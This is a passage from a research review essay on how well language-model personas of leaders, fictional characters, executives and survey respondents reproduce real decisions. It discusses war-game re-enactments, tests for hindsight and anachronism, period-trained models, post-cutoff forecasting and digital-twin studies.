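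The hardline run shows that an instruction about temperament can change the outcome, but not that the ordinary simulated Kennedy had the right temperament.

### Countries without leaders

Re-enactments of this kind go back to 2023, when *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan et al., 2023) simulated the outbreak of both world wars and the Warring States period in ancient China. In the 1960s, human participants had played governments in similar exercises while a computer calculated the consequences. Hua and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, each playing a country under a disguised name. A profile described the country's political system, armed forces, resources, history, main policies and public mood. After a triggering event, such as the assassination of an archduke, each country could mobilise, seek an alliance, declare war or send messages. A second model checked that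 its moves were allowed and made sense.

Over seven runs of the 1914 crisis, GPT-4 scored 77.78 on alliances, 54.60 on declarations of war and 92.09 on mobilisation. The mobilisation score is less than five points above the 87.5 that would result from predicting that all eight countries mobilised, since seven of them did. The answer key for declarations of war omits Britain's declaration against Germany on 4 August 1914, although that date falls within the period under study. The simulated Britain declared war on Germany in only one of the seven runs, and that correct declaration was scored as an error.

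Hua and colleagues were among the first to test whether such a simulation relies on reasoning or on memorized history. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of a false history in which the assassination did not lead to a world war. The simulation still ended in a world war, which they took as evidence that it was not relying on memory. But GPT-3.5 had scored only 7.83 on declarations of war before the fine-tuning, so it had little accurate recall to disrupt. The disguised names may also have kept the model from applying the false history.

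Their other test is more informative. They restored the real names and told the models to reproduce history:

| GPT-4 on 1914 | Alliances | Declarations of war | Mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised names | 77.78 | 54.60 | 92.09 |
| Real names, told to follow history | 97.43 | 14.17 | 100.00 |

With real names and different instructions, all three models gave nearly the same answers in every run. They did badly on declarations of war because they listed those from the whole conflict instead of just its first weeks. With disguised names, answers varied between models and from run to run, so the models were probably not repeating the historical record. They could still have drawn on a vaguer memory that an assassination like this one led to a war between two alliances. Only more direct tests for hindsight could detect that. Because the names and the instructions changed together, the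 test can't show the effect of the names alone.

WarAgent offers little evidence about individual leaders. The "leadership" part of each country's profile describes a political system, and Hua and colleagues varied only the other five parts because leadership was hard to quantify. They did vary temperament through the general instructions. Countries told to be aggressive declared war in the first round, while countries told to be cautious declared no wars in ten rounds. Yet tripling the size of France's army and cutting Germany's to a third made no clear difference. If a few words about temperament affect the outcome more than the balance of forces does, a biography that calls a leader "cautious" may determine in advance how a simulated crisis ends.

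The set-up also pushed the countries toward war. In three runs, Hua and colleagues replaced the triggering event with a sunny day on which nothing special happened, and all eight countries had still mobilised by the fifth round. The instructions described the exercise as a war game, and most of the available moves concerned war or alliances. The researchers concluded that a conflict like the First World War was bound to happen eventually, although none of those three runs produced a war.

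Later work has not come much closer to simulating individual leaders. *BattleAgent* (Lin, Hua and colleagues, 2024) simulated the commanders at Crécy, Poitiers, Agincourt and Falkirk, but based their profiles mainly on the state of the army. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) moved from past wars to possible future ones, which have no historical record to compare with the simulation. The two characters in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (Colmenero-Fernández and Ortega Alvarado, 2026) are invented Iron Age villagers haggling over a sword.

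### Predicting decisions in novels

Novels offer far more decisions with known answers than crises do. *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025) collects 2,512 decisions by characters in 470 novels. For each, a model received information from the story up to that point and chose among four options. In one example, Jean Valjean must decide whether to reveal his identity to save an innocent man. GPT-4 wrote the three wrong options to be plausible for an ordinary person, which makes it harder to score well by ignoring the character.

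The best result, 65.28% compared with 25% for guessing, came from two-step retrieval. The model first picked out the parts of the character's description that were relevant to the decision, then used them to search the novel for related passages. Xu and colleagues did not test a model with no information about the character, but they came close by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro only passages found by a simple keyword search. It scored 28.51%, barely above chance. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from what the model learns about the character, which none of the crisis re-enactments can show.

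Here too, Gemini did better with a description by literary experts (56.90%) than with the better of two kinds of model-written summary (48.92%). Condensing the story also loses a lot of information. Three students who read the full text before each decision were right 92.01% of the time, but only 72.17% of the time when they saw the same condensed profile as the best models. Gemini did slightly worse with the full text than with the profile, so it could not use the extra detail as the students did. The students covered only six novels, and newer models may handle long texts better.

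Popularity inflated the models' accuracy, which was noticeably higher on novels with more than 5,000 online reviews, even though Xu and colleagues had replaced the names of characters and places. Less popular novels gave about the same results as novels published after the training cutoff, so the researchers excluded the most popular ones. Applying the same rule to historical crises would exclude the Cuban Missile Crisis first.

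The 2024 version of *Character is Destiny* suggests that predicting a person's decisions depends heavily on knowing their motive. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67.95% to 96.87% when it received the character's motive along with the profile. However, the sample motive for Valjean includes the answer, that he decides to turn himself in. A version that gave only his values and beliefs would show how many wrong choices come from misjudging the motive.

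Novelists also arrange events so that choices reveal character, while presidents often have to react to events. With the best retrieval method, GPT-4 was right on 70% of the decisions driven by personality but only 57% of those driven by external conflict, which are more like the decisions made in a missile crisis.

### Comparing how leaders reason

Kennedy's reasoning during the crisis is unusually well documented because he secretly recorded many of the meetings with his advisers, known as ExComm. On 27 October, he kept arguing that most people would think it reasonable to trade the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, while most of his advisers resisted the idea. Historians could code each speaker's reasons by Pandey and Jajoo's method, and a model would have to predict Kennedy's reasons from what he knew before a given meeting.

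The advisers would make a good comparison group. If the simulated Kennedy's reasons matched those of Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, as closely as they matched Kennedy's own, the simulation would have reproduced the group's shared reasoning but nothing specific to Kennedy. Two problems would remain. Transcripts of the recordings have been in print for decades, so a model may have memorised them. Kennedy also knew he was being recorded, and most of the others did not.

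Political psychologists have their own methods for profiling leaders they can't interview. Operational code analysis infers a leader's beliefs about conflict from public speech. As War on the Rocks describes it, the modern version uses a computer to sort a leader's statements about other actors, and about the leader's own approach, into cooperative ones, such as promises and appeals, and hostile ones, such as threats and punishments. A simple index for either group of statements is:

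index = (cooperative statements − hostile statements) / (cooperative statements + hostile statements)

A leader who describes other countries' behaviour as cooperative 30 times and hostile 70 times scores −0.4, which indicates that he sees the world as hostile. If his statements about his own approach score +0.4, he sees himself as conciliatory in a hostile world. Dyson (2017) used the method to ask whether Vladimir Putin was a strategist or an opportunist.

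Leadership trait analysis measures more general characteristics, such as distrust of others, need for power and conceptual complexity. Someone who often says "possibly" scores as a more complex thinker than someone who often says "certainly". Özdamar, Halistoprak and Young, in *Do Campaign Speeches Predict Foreign Policy*, combined the two methods to examine Donald Trump's policies in the Middle East and North Africa.

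Researchers could apply both methods to a simulated leader's speech and compare the resulting profile with the real leader's, with those of colleagues and with the model's default profile. No published study appears to have done this, though such work could easily exist under another name. The closest is probably *Simulating U.S. Presidents for a Friendly Chat* by Nour, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2026). They built 60 simulated presidents from inaugural addresses, asked each one what influences the economy, and turned the answers into maps of cause and effect. To validate the answers, they had other language models guess which president was most likely to have given each one. This shows that the answers are recognisable, but the guessing models may share the simulator's popular image of a president such as Lincoln.

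A matching profile would not establish reasoning fidelity, because word counts don't distinguish sincere threats and promises from insincere ones, speechwriters draft many of the words, and a language model is good at copying how often a person uses certain expressions. The recordings would allow a harder test. If Kennedy's profile became more cooperative between 16 and 27 October, the simulated Kennedy's profile should too, and for similar reasons.

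### One crisis, one outcome

A re-enactment can match the outcome of a crisis without matching the decisions that led to it. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), models played the Cuban missile crisis as a game with a tree of possible moves, and a program selected the path on which each side made its best reply at every point. Of 60 such paths, 93% ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. But only about half began with the recorded opening move, so many must have reached de-escalation from a different one.

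Peaceful endings may also reflect the model's default behavior. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* tested eight models on 400 expert-written foreign-policy scenarios and found noticeable differences in their recommendations, including on military escalation. A simulated Kennedy might therefore keep the peace with one model but not with another. In one experiment in *From Script to Stage*, 80% of 243 combinations of conditions ended in some form of peace. Because peace was so common, a peaceful ending is weak evidence that the simulation captures the president who was in office.

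Even without these problems, a single historical outcome is weak evidence about which simulation is more accurate. Suppose the crisis ends peacefully in 95% of one simulation's runs and 80% of another's. The peaceful outcome in 1962 favours the first by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Someone who had thought both equally likely to be accurate should now give the first a 54% chance. Running each simulation a thousand more times would make the two percentages more precise, but there would still be only one real outcome to compare them with.

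Judging simulations against the historical outcome may favour the less accurate one. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, a faithful simulation should end in war in at least a third of its runs. But because the crisis ended peacefully, a simulation that always ends in peace would look more accurate.

Scoring ten dates instead of one ending helps less than it seems to. Three of the ten actions that Guo and colleagues list were wholly or partly Soviet. Of the American ones, the televised address and the search for regional support mostly carried out the decision to blockade, so a simulation that got that decision right would probably get the others right too. A standard formula estimates how many independent decisions a group of related ones is worth:

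effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of decisions and r is the average correlation between getting one decision right and getting another right. With ten decisions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of decisions is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

More evidence would require studying more crises. Kennedy also faced the Bay of Pigs, Berlin and Laos, and researchers could pool his decisions with those of other leaders, scoring each persona against the model's default. Invented crises can supply further decisions if human experts play them too, but those decisions would be the experts', not Kennedy's. An easier check is to put Eisenhower or Nixon in Kennedy's place and run the same script. Nobody knows what either man would have done, but if all three simulated presidents order a blockade, the match with history is no evidence that the simulation has captured Kennedy.

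## Tests for hindsight, anachronism and popular image

A simulated Kennedy may order a blockade because the persona captures how Kennedy thought, or because the model was trained on accounts of the blockade's success. Later text can contaminate a simulated leader in three ways. It can introduce hindsight, which is knowledge of how events turned out, and anachronism, which is knowledge of things from after the person's time. It can also lead the persona to copy the leader's popular image, resembling the figure in films and school lessons more than the one in the documents.

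Thomas (2026) gives an example of hindsight in a conference talk, *The Miranda Hypothesis*. He asked a simulated Abraham Lincoln of 1847 when a president may go to war without Congress. The persona defended strong presidents because history had "vindicated those who acted to preserve the Union", although the Civil War was still fourteen years away. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested for anachronism in *CHARM* by asking a simulated William Shakespeare what he usually does when his smartphone battery dies, a question to which any practical answer is a mistake. Thomas's example of popular image is a simulated Alexander Hamilton who presented himself as a consistent opponent of slavery, much like the hero of the 2015 musical *Hamilton*. The persona left out the real man's part in transactions involving enslaved people.

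Hindsight inflates backtest scores. An anachronism such as a mention of smartphones probably changes few decisions, but it shows that the model isn't limiting itself to what the person knew. A popular image can raise or lower the score, depending on whether it matches the historical record of the decision. It can also pass every date check, because some leaders become legends in their own lifetimes.

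### Recognising a boundary without respecting it

Han and colleagues tested whether a persona that recognises the limits of its character's knowledge also stays within them. Their benchmark has 40 characters, of whom 20 are historical. Ten of these are real people, including Queen Victoria, Confucius and Qin Shi Huang, the first emperor of China. The other ten are fictional and include the boxer Rocky Balboa, whom the researchers class as pre-1900 although the first Rocky film is set in the 1970s.

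Each model answered two kinds of question in separate conversations. An awareness question is direct, such as "Do you know what a smartphone is?", and the right answer is no. A compliance question mentions the smartphone as if it were familiar and offers five answers, and the right one is "I cannot answer that question". The questions covered modern concepts, later people such as Steve Jobs, and fictional characters such as the chess prodigy in *The Queen's Gambit*. The compliance gap is the share of cases in which the model passed the awareness question but failed the compliance question.

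| Model | Gap for modern concepts | Gap for later people and characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.2% | 30.1% |

GPT-5.5 handled modern concepts far better than GPT-4o but did worse on later people and characters. GPT-5.5 gave the factually correct answer in 519 of its 643 failures on people and characters, so it was mostly drawing on later knowledge. GPT-4o did so in only about a tenth of its failures and otherwise chose a false answer, so it was mostly making things up. The outcome of a crisis is a specific fact about named people, so the results on people are probably the better guide to hindsight. If so, a newer model may sound more in period than an older one and still reveal more hindsight.

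The multiple-choice format probably raises these rates, because the persona plays along with the question in four of the five options. A simulated Victoria might simply express confusion in open conversation, which Han and colleagues plan to test. They also found larger gaps for characters from English-speaking countries and Spain (50% or more on average) than for Korean and Indonesian ones (just under 40%), although these regional differences varied considerably between models. Models may be worse at withholding knowledge when their training data contains a lot about a character, which would be a problem for simulations of famous leaders.

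GPT-4o's accuracy on later people and characters rose from 10.4% to 80.6% when it answered the awareness question before the compliance question in the same conversation. Han and colleagues caution that the model may just have been staying consistent with its previous "no". Even with this change, a simulated leader can decline to discuss how a crisis ended and still choose the option that worked. CHARM would not detect this because it measures only what the persona says.

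Researchers often try to prevent hindsight with an instruction such as "use only information from before 2016". In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) tested whether models understand dates well enough to follow such an instruction. They first checked that a model knew the year of every event and then asked it to put the events in order. GPT-4.1 always ordered two events correctly, but it ordered five correctly only 45% of the time and never ordered twenty correctly. Its errors on longer lists were mostly small, but it also struggled to pick out the items that met a condition, which is closer to what a date limit requires. GPT-5 made no errors on these tasks when it used medium or high reasoning effort. Recent models can therefore work out which events came before a given date, but CHARM suggests that they may still use later information.

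### Hiding the name

Researchers have tested the influence of a character's popular image by removing the name it is attached to. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) replaced each character's name in the prompt with "anonymous character". The researchers restored the real names before scoring so that their absence would not affect the marks, then compared the scores with those from the ordinary prompt. If a persona scores worse without its name, part of its performance came from what the model associates with the name and not from the description.

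Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, turned this idea into two scores from 1 to 10 and applied them to characters from 16 novels. Source invariance measures how similar a persona's answers are with and without the name. Alias fidelity measures how well the answer without the name matches a reference answer for the character. Qwen3 8B scored 8.67 for source invariance and 7.52 for alias fidelity in English when given a plain written summary of the character. A description organised by traits and situations, with instructions for using it, raised the scores to 8.97 and 7.76.

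A model can score perfectly on source invariance by ignoring the persona altogether, because it then gives the same answers with and without the name. Alias fidelity only partly guards against this, because the model's default often happens to fit the character, as *ANIMASK* showed. The small models in this test may also have known little about the characters, in which case removing the names took away little information.

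*ACTOR* (2026), which also simulates literary characters, found that adding names and book titles improved the accuracy of every model tested. Models trained with the paper's method gained 0.51 to 1.82 percentage points, less than the others. Training a model to use the description and the scene may therefore reduce its dependence on the name.

It is harder to judge how much a simulation depends on the name when the leader is real. Given the name "Kennedy", a model can draw on accurate knowledge as well as the legend, and a name-hiding test can't separate them. The name is also hard to hide, since a description of a young Catholic president facing Soviet missiles identifies him. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman cite a similar problem in finance, where hiding company names worked for short headlines but models could still identify the companies in longer documents. A more informative test would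 attach the wrong name. If a persona with Kennedy's description and Richard Nixon's name made the same decisions as the model's usual Nixon, the description would have very little effect.

Contamination can also enter when a model writes the description. Sturgill and Choi (2026), in *CHRONODOSSIER*, had models write long biographies of invented people, one section at a time. When the model saw all the facts about a person, 29 of 100 sections included a fact from a different topic. When it saw only the facts relevant to the section, none did. The test concerned topics, not dates, but it suggests that a model asked to describe Kennedy in October 1962 should receive no later facts.

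### The Miranda hypothesis

Thomas, a data scientist, named his hypothesis after Lin-Manuel Miranda, who wrote *Hamilton*. It goes back at least to February 2026, when it appeared in Thomas's *The Halpern Memo* (2026), part of an exchange with the historian Rick Halpern. It makes three claims:

1. For some famous people, training data contain far more recent popular material than writing by the people themselves.
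2. Learning to predict text does not teach a model to trust a letter from 1789 over a social media post from 2019, so the model blends the two.
3. The result is a fluent composite that does not match the person at any actual moment of their life.

Thomas adds that post-training may make the problem worse, because human raters have absorbed the same popular image of Hamilton and will reward answers that fit it. The British experiment with imitated politicians makes this plausible, since its raters gave high marks for authenticity to answers that differed in content from the politicians' real ones. Personality tests would not catch the problem either, because a persona could have Hamilton's ambition and combativeness and still reason like the character in the musical.

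Thomas's evidence is a few examples. When he asked the simulated Hamilton why he worked so hard, the answer focused on being an orphan and an immigrant and on leaving a legacy, which are themes of the musical. But the musical was based on Ron Chernow's 2004 biography, so a model could have learned this version of Hamilton without the musical. Thomas also points out that the Federalist Papers, the essays Hamilton wrote with two others, contain only about 175,000 words, far less than the material inspired by the musical. He hasn't measured how much of either is in any model's training data, or what effect it has.

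The slavery example is stronger because the answer left out facts that a historian would consider essential, but the source of the omission is still unclear. The model may have learned it from the musical, from older and more flattering accounts of the founders, or from post-training that favours morally agreeable answers. The last would be drift toward the default rather than an effect of Hamilton's popular image. Asking the same question of a persona of a less famous politician with a similar record would help distinguish these explanations.

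### An experiment without results

Thomas proposes to test the hypothesis with what he calls the Prism Experiment, which uses Lincoln because his reasoning changed so much within a short time. The persona speaks from one of four moments:

- 1847, when Lincoln was a congressman opposed to President Polk's war with Mexico
- 1858, when he opposed slavery in debates but denied favouring citizenship for Black Americans
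- 1860, when he promised not to interfere with slavery where it existed
- 1862 to 1865, when he was the wartime president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation

At each moment, the model receives Lincoln's own writings from the time, a modern biography, or only the date. Five questions in each of the twelve combinations produce 60 answers. A historian who does not know which material the model received then scores them:

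score = 0.40 × freedom from anachronism + 0.35 × consistency with the documents + 0.25 × plausibility in context

The scoring gives no credit for sounding like Lincoln. Thomas predicts that the personas given only a date will be the most anachronistic and those given Lincoln's own writings the least. He expects the persona based on the biography to seem coherent but be misleading, because biographers tend to make a life look more orderly than it was.

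Thomas says he fixed the questions, scoring and predictions in advance but has not yet run the experiment at scale. The 1847 answer about war powers is a single example from the version with only a date. He contrasts it with a February 1848 letter in which Lincoln argued that the Constitution gave Congress the power to declare war so that no one man could take the country into one. Thomas has not shown that a persona with period documents does better.

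The scoring may also favour his prediction. Consistency with the documents counts for 35% of the score, and one version of the persona has those documents in its prompt, so that version could score well by paraphrasing them. A fairer test would hold back some of Lincoln's writings from each period and ask about the arguments in them, although any modern model was probably trained on his collected works.

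Spotting an anachronism can also require considerable expertise. The simulated Lincoln spoke of the "energy and dispatch" that the presidency requires, which Thomas treats as part of the modern composite. Yet Hamilton used both "energy" and "despatch" to argue for a strong executive in 1788. Lincoln could have known the phrase in 1847, but his letter shows that he would not have used it to defend Polk. The simulation attributed another man's argument to him, and a search for words from the wrong century would miss that mistake.

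### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on old text, because having a modern model imitate the period doesn't seem to be enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found that giving a modern model examples of period prose did not make it write in the style of the period. Fine-tuning produced text that an automated judge classified as authentic, but human readers could still distinguish it from real period prose.

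In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. The usual method of teaching a model to answer questions relies on examples written by modern people or models. To avoid these, the team built the example answers from old documents, allowing only words in the source passage and a short list of common function words.

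The researchers tested for leakage by asking the model about events before and after 1913. A correct answer had to give the year and some information not in the question.

| Model | Cutoff | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' best version | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The 1913 model had still learned some later facts, including that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 and that a conference in Washington established the International Labour Organization in 1919. An earlier version even described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced two of these leaks to serial publications. The catalogue sometimes dates a volume by the year its series began, so volumes of the *Journal of the House of Representatives* from the 1960s or later could be dated 1789.

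The model's leakage rate was only 0.1%, but it recalled just 6.2% of the events it should have known. A fairer measure is the ratio of the two rates, which shows that the model recalled later events about 1.6% as often as earlier ones. Under a looser standard that did not require the year, the rates were 0.6% and 20.3%, a ratio of about 3%. Facts are also the easiest kind of leakage to find. Luo and colleagues warn that the model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, which their test would not detect. Talkie-1930, a larger model from another team, correctly named the US president of 1936 despite its cutoff.

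A model that recalls so little history would simulate Lincoln poorly, even without leakage. Its training text is mostly British and American books, which contain little of what leaders read in confidential papers. Its cutoff date is also wrong for most purposes. The 1913 model's training text contains nothing about Kennedy but includes accounts of the Civil War, so a simulation of Lincoln in 1847 built on it would still have hindsight. Avoiding that would require a separate model for each decision, trained on text that ends just before it.

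A period model reflects the outlook of a whole era's writing, not that of a particular person. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a newsletter article about Talkie-1930, compares using such a model to talking to the "collective consciousness of an era". Thomas similarly objects that a model trained on text up to 1789 would not be influenced by the musical *Hamilton*, but its version of Hamilton would still blend what everyone had written about him by then, including his enemies.

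Models with more recent cutoffs may be more useful. Luo and colleagues cite families of models with a separate version for each year from 2000 to 2024, although the largest has only 4 billion parameters. Researchers could use them to repeat the Federal Reserve backtests, choosing for each meeting a model trained only on text from before it. They could also test the Miranda hypothesis directly. If the musical created the composite Hamilton, a persona built on the 2014 version should differ noticeably from one built on the 2024 version.

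### Testing on events after the cutoff

Another remedy is to test an ordinary modern model on events after its training cutoff. Li, Li and Zhou did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), using the Middle East conflict that began in February 2026. They chose this approach partly because earlier research had found that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably work.

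They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, from the eve of the first US and Israeli strikes on Iran to an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries. At each moment, five models received news articles published up to then and estimated the probability of particular developments, such as Iran attacking Gulf states. There were 42 questions with checkable answers. The score compares each probability with the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

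score = 1 − average of |probability − outcome|

The models averaged 0.72, compared with 0.5 for answering 50% every time. They did best on economic consequences (0.79) and worst on the widening of the war and on political signalling (0.67 each). These two categories depend most on what leaders decide, so low scores there matter for simulating leaders. But the economic average comes from nine questions and the political signalling average from seven.

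This way of scoring also rewards overconfidence. If a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.58, while one who always says 100% will average 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive models may look better than they are, and they give the scores less weight than their reading of the models' reasoning.

Information from the future may have reached the models even in this study. The study quotes an answer for 28 February that discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. The answer may be filed under the wrong date, or a news page may have been edited after publication. The researchers also wrote the questions once the events were under way, and asking a model whether Iran might disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz gives it a hint that disruption is worth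 considering.

The larger limitation is that the models estimated, as analysts, whether the United States would strike Iran, rather than deciding as Donald Trump. An analyst can correctly forecast a strike from ship movements without knowing how the president weighs risks. And a faithful simulation of a leader might forecast poorly, because leaders misjudge their opponents.

The same news articles could support a test of simulated leaders. A model playing Trump would choose among the options open to the president at each moment, and researchers would measure how much better it predicted his choices than the same model did without the persona. Some errors would reflect missing information rather than a poor likeness, because the real president had intelligence briefings that no newspaper printed. The test would largely remove hindsight but not the influence of Trump's popular image, because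 these models were trained on years of commentary about him.

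## Experiments in which the real person answers the same questions

Researchers can ask a living person and a simulation of that person the same new question, then compare the answers. They can't ask Kennedy what he would do in a new crisis. If the living person has only just answered, and in private, the answer can't be in the model's training data. Researchers can also ask many people the same question to see whether the simulation predicts this person's answer or just the most common one. They can repeat the question later to see how consistent the person is.

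Some leakage can still occur, because a model that has never seen a participant's answers may have read about the experiment if it is famous. Most participants are ordinary members of the public rather than leaders. Two studies from 2026 come closer to leaders by simulating senior executives, but only one compares the simulations with the executives' own answers.

### Finance chiefs

In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) simulated chief financial officers (CFOs). Every quarter, Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks ask CFOs to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The researchers took 6,075 answers that CFOs of public companies gave between 2002 and 2025 and had GPT-5.4 produce a corresponding answer for each one.

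The prompt gave the CFO's name and job title, along with company details such as industry, revenue and number of employees. If the CFO had taken part before, it also listed up to 12 answers from the previous three years and the model's own earlier forecasts for that person. The model could search the web but was instructed to use nothing from after the survey date.

Individual answers to the survey have never been published, and Duke's agreement with OpenAI bars the company from training on them. The model's training data could still include information about how the economy turned out. Graham and colleagues checked for this hindsight using the survey of early 2020, for which they set the date limit at 14 February. The simulated CFOs were no gloomier than in the preceding quarters, so their answers showed no sign that the model was drawing on information about the coming pandemic. This result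 is reassuring, but the check covers only one quarter.

The simulated answers explained 27% of the variation in the real ones. That share depended heavily on how many of the CFO's earlier answers the prompt contained.

| Earlier answers in the prompt | Responses | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,237 | 10% |
| One to three | 2,236 | 33% |
| More than three | 1,602 | 49% |

CFOs who respond often may be easier to predict, so the researchers tested different prompts on the same 3,594 responses. The company profile, web search, or both explained about 10% of the variation. The CFO's earlier answers alone explained 31%, and everything combined explained 38%. A few earlier answers to the same question therefore predicted a CFO's response much better than a description of the person's job and company.

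The simulated answers helped to predict the real ones even after the researchers controlled for what the CFO had said a quarter earlier, so the model was not just repeating the last answer. The simulated answers also picked up some of the times when a CFO was more optimistic than usual, even after the researchers removed the changes that all CFOs shared. But Graham and colleagues don't report how well the average of a CFO's past answers would have done as a forecast. That average is the natural equivalent of persistence for interest rates, and without this comparison one can't tell how much the persona improves on it.

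The model gave nearly the same number for every CFO with no earlier answers. Within a given quarter, the spread of these simulated answers was only about 25% of the real spread, compared with 90% for CFOs with a history. Some of the 10% in the table may therefore reflect whether times were good or bad, since even giving all newcomers in a quarter the same answer would track the general mood over 23 years.

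The method did about as well when CFOs rated their optimism about their own company (24%), but it explained only 7% of the variation in their forecasts of revenue growth. Those forecasts are more volatile, and CFOs know things about orders and costs that no public source contains. A president also has private information that a simulation lacks.

Graham and colleagues do not claim that the model reasons as the CFOs do, and the sunscreen experiment described earlier suggests caution about assuming that it does. When Pandey and Jajoo used reasons to predict whether people would buy, the people's own reasons gave the best predictions, while simulated reasons often made the predictions worse.

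### Virtual chief executives

Most leaders have left speeches and interviews, though few have answered the same survey question a dozen times. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) set out to build personas of 181 CEOs of drug and biotechnology firms from this kind of material. They collected interviews, news articles and the CEOs' messages in annual reports, then used a text-analysis program to score each CEO's language on five moral concerns: harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

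The researchers first compared four kinds of persona for 25 of the CEOs. One used only demographic and career details, one used the texts through retrieval, one used the moral scores with the demographic details, and one combined the scores with the texts. Each persona filled in a standard questionnaire about the same five concerns. The personas with scores but no texts came closest to the CEOs' text-based scores, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.67 for four of the concerns and 0.18 for authority. Adding the texts weakened the match, and personas with only the texts hardly matched.

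Garzon-Vico and colleagues conclude that a psychological profile makes a persona more faithful than raw text does. But they marked the personas against scores that the winning personas already had in their prompts. The test shows that a model can turn a score for fairness into suitable answers about fairness. No CEO filled in the questionnaire, so the researchers couldn't tell from it which persona was most like the CEO.

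The same gap affects the main experiment. All 181 personas judged six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several others, and the researchers compared their judgments with those of 307 ordinary participants from a 2015 study. Participants who cared more about harm were less willing to accept the sacrifice. This link was significantly weaker among the personas. The researchers interpret the difference as a realistic "CEO flavor", since executives may reason more coolly about outcomes.

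A simpler explanation is that the personas' moral scores had little stable effect on their judgments. Personas more concerned with authority accepted the sacrifice more readily in all five runs when the prompt told them to consider one score at a time, but less readily in four of five runs when they could use every score. Under the second prompt, the five moral concerns together explained at most 1.5% of the variation in the personas' judgments. Answers from even a dozen of the real CEOs would be better evidence of whether the personas judge as CEOs do than any comparison with the public.

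### Nineteen experiments with digital twins

The largest test of this kind used ordinary Americans. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the source of the consumer-fee result mentioned earlier, 1,784 people and their digital twins answered the same new questions. Each twin was a GPT-4.1 persona whose prompt contained the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other topics. The researchers ran 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. They preregistered the studies, fixing the outcomes and main measures in advance.

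Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each question, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Average correlation |
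|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model without personal data | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full personal record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers score 63%, so an accuracy of 75% is less impressive than it sounds. Compared with the model default, the full record gives a skill of (0.748 − 0.734) / (1 − 0.734), or about 0.05. Twins given the full record were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The record improved the correlation more than the accuracy, so the twins were somewhat better at ranking people than at predicting each person's actual answer. But the correlation was still weak at 0.20, about the same as the correlation between height and intelligence.

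Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- Twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the model default than to the person's own answers.
- Twins relied on stereotypes. Those with the full record answered much like those with only demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of an individual one.
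- Twins represented some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- Twins had ideological leanings. They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and they were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Twins were too rational. They knew too much and avoided mistakes that people commonly make.

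The weak correlation is partly due to the personal records, which evidently contain little information about how someone will answer an unrelated question. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical program on the same records, together with other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 such answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which were given none of these answers, did as well as the program did with about 180.

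Changing the model did not help much either. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and found diminishing returns from adding more information once the prompt contained about three-quarters of what was available.

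### How the average answer inflates accuracy

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why twins can look accurate while capturing little about individuals. Most of their accuracy comes from predicting the item mean, the average answer people give to a question. In this invented example, three senators rate their support for two policies from 0 to 100, and a simulation predicts the average answer for each of them.

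| | Disaster relief | Fuel tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 20 |
| Ben | 80 | 10 |
| Cal | 70 | 30 |
| Simulation of each senator | 80 | 20 |

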